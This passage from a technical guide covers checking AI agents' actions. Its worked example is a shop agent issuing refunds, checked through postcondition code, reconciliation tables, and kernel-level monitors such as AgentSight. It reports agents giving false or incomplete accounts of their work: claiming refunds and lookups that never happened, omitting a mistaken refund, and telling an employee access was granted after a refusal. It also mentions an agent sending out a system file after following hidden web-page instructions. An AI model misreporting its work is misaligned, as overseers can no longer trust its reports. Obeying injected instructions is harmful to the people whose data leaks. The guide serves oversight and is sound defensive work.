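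Checks also take time and work. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a model gathers evidence about another agent's work on a computer, making tens of tool and model calls for each run it verifies. The paper describes the system as better suited to sorting recorded runs than to interactive use. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* notes that software can't work out from an API call alone what a successful result looks like, so someone has to write the success condition for each task. A check on refunds needs a credential that can read the provider's records, and anyone who steals it can read them too.

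Advocates of checking every write can point to the limited evidence that agents make changes safely. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) surveyed agents that help run networks and cloud services. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that search and diagnose, but much less for agents that change configurations. In their example of an agent responding to a slow service, every write goes through policy checks and a gradual rollout that reverses itself if problems appear.

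Choosing which writes to check is also error-prone. Waghmare and Sufi compared their risk classes with the servers' tool annotations for 481 tools and found that 118 differed. For 20 tools, the annotations would have let a call through where the risk classes required approval. The pair's labels are also uncertain. When one of them reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, he agreed with 75 of 148 labels and rated 67 of the tools as harder to undo than their labels indicated. A team that sorts its tools by risk will put some of them in the wrong group, and checking every write avoids that mistake.

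The dispute is partly about two kinds of check, and the high costs come from open-ended verification, in which a model has to decide what to look at. Looking up one refund by its number takes a single query, and the shop has to define the condition only once. For writes like refunds, checking every call is usually less work than deciding which ones to skip, and the 4.44-dollar threshold isn't worth the extra code. The effects of a shell command can't all be checked in one place, so the shop has to choose which commands to check.

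| Tool | Starting decision |
|---|---|
| Search | Log only, with an occasional audit of outside servers |
| File write | Log only if the file has a version history; otherwise check |
| Shell command | Check commands that change something another step relies on |
| Database update | Check every update |
| Refund | Check every refund |
| Email | Check the recipient and attachments before sending, and check again before any retry |
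| Deployment | Check every deployment once it has finished |
| Ticket comment | Log only |

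## Checking the system and matching it to the log

To check every refund, the shop needs a program that finds the refund at the payment provider, compares it with what the customer should have received, and confirms that the agent's call produced it. The last step is easy to skip, because a refund of the right amount on the right order looks correct even if the agent didn't issue it.

### Steps of a postcondition check

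1. Name the system of record. For a refund this is the payment provider. The shop's own order table may only repeat what the tool server wrote there.
2. Write the expected condition before the call, using the customer's request.
3. Read the current state before the first attempt.
4. After the response or the timeout, read the state again with access that can't change anything.
5. If the result is inconclusive, wait and read again, up to a set limit.
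6. Record true, false or unknown in the log under the call's identifier, along with both readings.

For the broken lamp, the condition is that the payment for order 1042 has exactly one new refund, for 40 dollars, with the key `1042-lamp-1` and the status "paid".

The expected values should come from the request because a condition built from the call's own arguments can't detect a wrong call. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* writes the condition for its invoice task as

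C(S′) = [row exists] ∧ [row's invoice number = call's invoice number] ∧ [row's amount = call's amount]

where S′ is the state after the call and ∧ means "and". This tests whether the software did what the call specified. If the agent had requested a refund on order 1024 by mistake, a condition of this kind would look for a refund on order 1024, find it and return true.

A condition can also leave out part of the task. The same study requires exactly one welcome message for each new customer, but its published condition tests only the customer's status and activation time, so a customer with two welcome messages would satisfy it.

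The condition should also cover changes that should not happen. In one task in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the built-in checks tested whether an incident had been reopened and whether a linked change request still had the right status. Agents did damage in 58 runs. The 37 runs that altered the change request's status failed the checks, but the 21 that damaged something else, such as its description or closing notes, all passed. One task can't show how common such damage is, but any check that reads only the fields named in the goal would miss damage to other fields.

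The first reading keeps the shop from crediting the agent with something that was already true. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which generates training tasks for agents, tests each target condition on the starting state and rewrites the task if the condition already holds. The shop can't rewrite a customer's request, but it can subtract the first reading from the later one. It should take the first reading only once per refund, before the first attempt, because a reading taken just before a retry might already include the refund from that attempt.

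In Python, the comparison could look like this:

```python
def check_refund(before, after, key, cents, wait_over):
    if before is None or after is None:
        return "unknown"                # a read failed
    new = [r for number, r in after.items() if number not in before]
    ours = [r for r in new if r["key"] == key]
    if len(ours) > 1 or any(r["cents"] != cents for r in ours):
        return "false"                  # duplicate or wrong amount
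    if len(new) > len(ours):
        return "unknown"                # another new refund as well
    if not ours:
        return "false" if wait_over else "unknown"
    return {"paid": "true", "rejected": "false"}.get(
        ours[0]["status"], "unknown")
```

`before` and `after` hold the refunds on the order's payment, listed by refund number. If the payment had no refunds at the start, the function gives these results:

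| Refunds at the provider afterward | Result |
|---|---|
| R-77, 40.00 USD, key `1042-lamp-1`, paid | True |
| R-77, 40.00 USD, key `1042-lamp-1`, queued | Unknown |
| R-77, 0.40 USD, key `1042-lamp-1`, paid | False |
| R-77 and R-78, both with key `1042-lamp-1` | False |
| R-77 with the key, and R-79 without one | Unknown |
| None, two seconds after the call | Unknown |
| None, after the full wait | False |

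### Reading through a separate route

The easiest check is to call `list_refunds` on the tool server that issued the refund. This would catch a lost call, but it could repeat the server's own mistakes. For example, the faulty conversion pays 40 cents instead of 40 dollars. If `list_refunds` also confuses cents with dollars, it will report the provider's figure of 40 cents as 40 dollars.

| Where the check reads | Refund R-77 |
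|---|---|
| `list_refunds` on the same tool server | 40.00 USD |
| The provider's own interface, with a read-only key | 0.40 USD |

The two tools may also share a cache or a login, or go down at the same time. A separate script with its own read-only key avoids most of these problems. If that isn't possible, the shop can still use `list_refunds`, but the log should name the source of each reading so that a reviewer can give readings from that tool less weight.

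The checking program should also work without the agent's account of what it did. In *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate desktop software, a separate checker starts when the agent declares the task finished. It receives the original instruction and read-only access to the machine, but not the agent's messages or plan. It has to find the file or database that the task names, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. For the shop, such a checker would reject a text file in which the agent had written "refund confirmed".

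A check of the response is weaker still, even if its developers call it a postcondition. In an example from *ToolGate* (2026), a weather tool returns a temperature and a weather condition but no humidity, and the system marks the call as failed because humidity is a required field. This catches malformed responses, but a complete response with the wrong temperature would pass.

### Waiting, and the third result

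A check made too early can miss a refund that the provider has already stored. The shop can issue test refunds, time how long each takes to appear, and set the time limit for checking well beyond the slowest. It might check after one second, five seconds, thirty seconds and finally five minutes.

One successful reading isn't enough if something can later reverse the effect. *Incident-Arena* (2026) altered a repair task so that an outside process put a database fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved after a test write happened to succeed between two recurrences. On the unaltered task, all 17 agents repaired the fault and reported it correctly. Since a bank can still reject a paid refund, the shop should read the status again the next day.

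A check that can only return true or false has to return one of them even when the reading failed or came too early. If it returns false, the agent may refund the customer a second time, and if it returns true, the customer may get no refund. A third result, "unknown", lets the shop hold back both the retry and the email to the customer until it has better evidence.

The third result, unknown, is useful only if the code that receives it treats it differently from the other two. In the algorithm in *Verified Tool Calls*, with one retry allowed, an unknown result also ends as "failure", so the difference between them is lost. *StructAgent* (2026) also has three results, and when its stored-state check returns None, it judges from what the verifier can observe. That may be acceptable for a desktop task, but a person should check any refund that is still unknown after the last reading.

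The gateway's log can hold the result as a third entry for the call:

```json
{
  "event": "postcondition_checked",
  "call": "c-5521",
  "time": "2026-10-05T10:15:08.410Z",
  "source": "payment provider, read-only key",
  "before": [],
  "after": ["R-77"],
  "result": "true"
}
```

### An experiment on closing claims

*Callability Is Not Operability* measured whether such checks make agents' closing claims more accurate. It ran each task in pairs that differed only in whether the agent had a verification step. The faults were false responses that reported success when the requested change had not happened, or failure when the requested state already held. The benchmark checked each closing claim against the stored state and a separate record of events.

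Three models took part: Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Over 144 matched pairs, verification reduced incorrect closing claims by 27.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 18.1 to 37.5. That average hides large differences between the models:

| Model | Reduction in incorrect closing claims |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 35.4 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.9 points |
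| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol received the verification evidence and could use it, but gained nothing because its closing reports were already cautious enough to avoid the false claims that the test provoked. The comparison between models covers only eight groups of tasks, so the ranking could easily change with other tasks.

The effect was larger when only some parts of an action took place but the response overstated what was complete. In 27 further pairs of this kind, verification raised the share of correct closing claims by 51.9 points (interval 25.9 to 77.8). This was a secondary test with a small sample, but the result fits the `close_return` example, where one response has to cover a refund, a stock count and an email.

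These are good results for the mechanism, but every run contained a fault the experimenter planted, so they don't show how often a working payment system misleads an agent. They also measure what agents claimed, so a cautious agent that writes "I could not confirm the refund" has made no false claim, even though the shop still doesn't know whether the customer has the money. The check is worth running with GPT-5.6 Sol too, because staff need the result even if it doesn't improve the agent's report.

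### Comparing the whole database in a test

The refund check reads only one payment, but a test environment can compare the whole database. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a sandbox with 507 tasks in areas such as retail, hotel booking and car insurance. Each attempt starts from the same stored data in an isolated session. When the agent finishes, a program compares the final database with the one a correct solution would leave, first by comparing hashes and then by listing the differences field by field. The agent may take any route to the result, but a missing record, a wrong value or an extra change fails the attempt.

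Li and colleagues then asked how many of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models would have looked complete to someone who had only the messages and calls.

| Signs of completion | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent ended the conversation cleanly | 84.9% |
| It also made a call that changes data | 80.9% |
| Its last tool response also had no explicit error | 67.2% |

In the database comparison, 77.6 percent of the failed attempts had a wrong value, 43.3 percent had an unintended extra change, and 25.4 percent had a missing change. An attempt could have more than one of these errors. The figures cover only failed attempts, so they don't measure how likely a clean-looking attempt is to be wrong.

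Someone checking a log could have caught some of these failures. In one case, an employee with read-only access to an internal application asked for write access. The log shows that the tool refused the agent's request because the employee already had access of some kind, but the agent told him it had updated his permissions.

In another case, the agent's report, the log and the database matched. A customer asked for more time to pay an insurance bill, the agent granted an extension, and the tool accepted it. The agent correctly reported that the account now had three payment arrangements in twelve months, but the company's limit for that customer was two. Only a comparison with the expected database, which contained no new extension, showed the mistake.

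This comparison works because the testers control the data. They know the starting state, nobody else edits it during the attempt, and they excluded tasks with more than one defensible outcome. In live work, other customers place orders while the agent works, staff correct records by hand, and no one has prepared a correct final database for each new request. Comparing the whole database would report many legitimate changes as errors.

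The shop can still use the method on a test copy before it releases a new version of the agent or the tool server. For live calls, it can compare a small area, such as one customer's records, and try to explain each difference. In 477 of its 507 tasks, Thinkingbox ignores what the agent tells the user, so an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass.

### Tying a stored change to a call

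When the shop finds refund R-77 at the provider, it needs a way to link the refund to call `c-5521`. Several identifiers can help, but each has a weakness.

| Identifier | What it establishes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Object number, such as R-77 | Which stored refund the tool server reported | The log has no number if the response never arrived |
| Idempotency key | Which attempts belong to the same refund | Refunds from staff or other software may have no key |
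| Record version | Which write produced the stored value | Some program writes without raising the version |
| Trace ID | Which piece of work caused the change | The tool server doesn't pass it on |
| Time | Which calls are close enough to consider | Clocks differ, and two people can act in the same second |

The object number is the most convenient identifier, but it is missing in the cases that need investigating, such as a timeout. The idempotency key is still available when the response is lost, because the sender already has it. *Verified Tool Calls* recommends that tools also provide operation identifiers and a way to check an operation's status.

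A trace ID helps only if it reaches the stored record. The tool server already receives it with the MCP request and can write it wherever the shop controls the database. Suppose that, after the provider has paid, the server also marks the order as refunded:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET    refund_status = 'refunded',
       version       = version + 1,
       last_trace    = '9c1e4b7a02d85f3661b0ce47a8f2d913'
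WHERE  id = '1042' AND version = 6;
```

If the database reports one changed row, this call created version 7. If it reports none, someone else had changed the order first. The `last_trace` column keeps only the latest writer, so a separate history table with one row per change is better. The shop can't add a column to the payment provider's records. If the provider accepts a reference with each refund, the server can put the trace ID there. Otherwise, the shop has to rely on the key.

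Without these identifiers, a change by someone else can look like the agent's. Suppose the order for three lamps is still open, and the connection fails before the agent's request reaches the payment provider:

```text
10:15:02  started  c-5521  issue_refund  order 1042, 40 USD, key 1042-lamp-1
10:15:32  ended    c-5521  timed_out, no response
```

A colleague, who has been on the phone with the same customer, issues a refund by hand at 10:15:09:

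| Refund | Order | Amount | Created | Key | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-77 | 1042 | 40 USD | 10:15:09 | None | Colleague's |

A check that matches on order, amount and time returns true. The agent then reports a refund it didn't make, and the shop counts a lost call as a success, which makes the tool look more reliable than it is. If the colleague was refunding a second broken lamp, the customer is still owed 40 dollars and the records won't show it. `check_refund` instead returns "unknown" because the new refund lacks the key, and a person who opens R-77 will find the colleague's account on it.

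A check can also wrongly indicate that a call failed. Suppose the agent changes a customer's phone number, creating version 12 of the record. Four seconds later, a colleague corrects a digit and creates version 13. A check that reads only the latest value returns false, and an agent that relies on it will write its own number again, undoing the correction. The version history shows that the agent's call worked and that someone later replaced its result.

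### Linking model traffic with operating-system events

A coding agent mostly changes files and starts processes, and neither carries an idempotency key. AgentSight, the monitoring tool from Zheng and colleagues, connects these changes to the model's output from outside the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, verified programs inside the operating system's kernel. One set of probes copies the text passing between the agent and the model while the encryption library holds it unencrypted. Another set records new processes, opened files and network connections.

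AgentSight then uses three signals to decide which events belong to which model response:

- Was the process started by the agent, or by another process that the agent started?
- Did the event come within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response?
- Do file names, addresses or commands in the response reappear in the event?

A second language model reads the linked events and writes an assessment. The matching uses rules of thumb, which could mix up two similar commands that are close together. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the rules link the wrong events.

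In tests on three tasks, with three runs each, AgentSight added 3.4 percent to the time for exploring a code repository, 4.9 percent for writing code and 0.4 percent for compiling, an average of 2.9 percent. In the first of three case studies, it reduced 521 events to 37 and exposed an agent that had sent out a system file after following hidden instructions on a web page. The second involved an agent that kept repeating a failing search, and the third involved a team of six agents that delayed one another by locking the same files. These cases show that the method can work, but three chosen cases can't establish how much it misses.

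This design has trouble with work that starts later. If the agent schedules a cleanup script for the next hour, the system's scheduler starts the script, so the new process isn't a descendant of the agent and falls well outside the time window. Two successors from 2026 address this by marking the files themselves.

In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) label each model interaction inside the kernel. The label passes to processes the agent starts, to files those processes write, and to programs that later open those files. In two case studies, the label connected an action to the interaction that led to it, once through a scheduled script and once through an instruction file that a later session read. They argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both links, but leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work. They also have no error rates for their own links, and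 a label can spread too far if many programs read the same file.

*Agent-Warden*, by Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), marks processes and ordinary files in a similar way but doesn't read the model's traffic. It can show that a file came from the agent's work but not which response led to it. When a marked process ends, its parent also receives a link, even if no data passed between them, so the record tends to include too much.

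| Tool | Basis for the link | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Process tree, time window, matching text | 0.4–4.9%; 1.7–4.5% when Bao and colleagues measured it |
| AgentLoupe | Labels on processes, files and connections | 4.5–8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | Marks on processes and files | 0.2–3.5% |

Each team used its own machines, and Cui and colleagues also used different workloads, so the figures aren't a ranking.

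All three tools observe the machine they run on. For `issue_refund`, probes on the agent's machine could record a connection to the gateway, but the refund goes into a database on the provider's machines, where the shop has no probes. The tools are therefore a good addition for the coding agent and the nightly cleanup script, but checking refunds still depends on the key and the provider's own records.

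### The three records of the broken-lamp case

The agent in the broken-lamp case claimed two refunds and a lookup of the courier's tracking record. Its log had three calls. With a query to the payment provider for both order numbers, the shop can complete the comparison:

| Action | Self-report | Tool-call log | Payment provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of 40 USD on order 1042 | Claimed | R-77 created | R-77, 40.00 USD, paid |
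| Refund of 20 USD on order 1042 | Claimed | Refused | No such refund |
| Refund of 40 USD on order 1024 | Not mentioned | R-76 created | R-76, 40.00 USD, paid |
| Lookup of the tracking record | Claimed | No call | Not applicable |

The provider confirms the first refund and shows that the mistaken one on order 1024 also went through. It can't confirm or refute the tracking claim, because a lookup changes nothing at the provider.

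Once a day, the shop should also list every refund in the provider's records made under the tool server's credentials and look for a log entry for each. Any refund without an entry points to a call that bypassed the gateway or to a missing part of the log.

### Combinations of report, log and state

The shop can look up the combination it found for any single refund in the table. "Yes" in the second column means the log has a call with a successful response, and "Yes" in the third means the right amount was refunded on the right order.

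| Report claims it | Log | State | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The refund worked | Confirm the count and the key, then close the case |
| Yes | Yes | No | Delay, a queued refund, a faulty response or a later reversal | Read again, then inspect the tool server's request to the provider |
| Yes | No | Yes | Someone else issued it, or the call bypassed the gateway | Look at the key and account on the stored refund |
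| Yes | No | No | A false claim, or a call the harness dropped | Check the log's coverage, then issue the refund if it is due |
| No | Yes | Yes | An action the agent left out | Compare it with what the customer asked for |
| No | Yes | No | An unreported call that failed later, or a faulty response | Read again, and don't retry until the cause is clear |
| No | No | Yes | A colleague's refund, or a call outside the log | Find the account, and replace the credentials if nobody recognizes it |
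| No | No | No | Nothing happened | Issue the refund if it is due |
| Either | Timed out | Yes | The call may have worked and lost its response | Match the key, and don't retry |
| Either | Timed out | No | The request probably never arrived | After the full wait, retry with the same key |
| Either | Any | Unknown | The evidence is incomplete | Hold the retry and the customer's email, and pass the case to a person |

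Actions in the first row can still be wrong. The insurance extension had a yes in all three columns but broke the company's rules. A report can also claim a broader outcome than a real action achieved, a gap that *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) identifies. For example, if the support agent writes "the customer's problem is solved", the refund may be real while the customer is still waiting for a replacement lamp. A reviewer should write down the outcome that the sentence implies and the evidence that would establish it.

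The same study recommends that a correction name the claim it revises, keep the work that the evidence supports, and state the remaining action and the record that would confirm it. For the broken-lamp case, the corrected summary could be:

- Refund R-77 of 40 dollars on order 1042 stands, and the provider shows it as paid.
- The claim of a 20 dollar delivery refund was wrong because the tool server refused the request. A staff member has to decide whether to refund the remaining 15 dollars, and the provider's record for order 1042 will show the payment if so.
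- Refund R-76 on order 1024 was a mistake that the first summary left out. A staff member has to decide whether to recover the 40 dollars, and the payment record for order 1024 will show any recovery.
- The claim about the courier's tracking record has no call behind it. Someone has to look up the parcel, and the harness log will then contain the courier's response.
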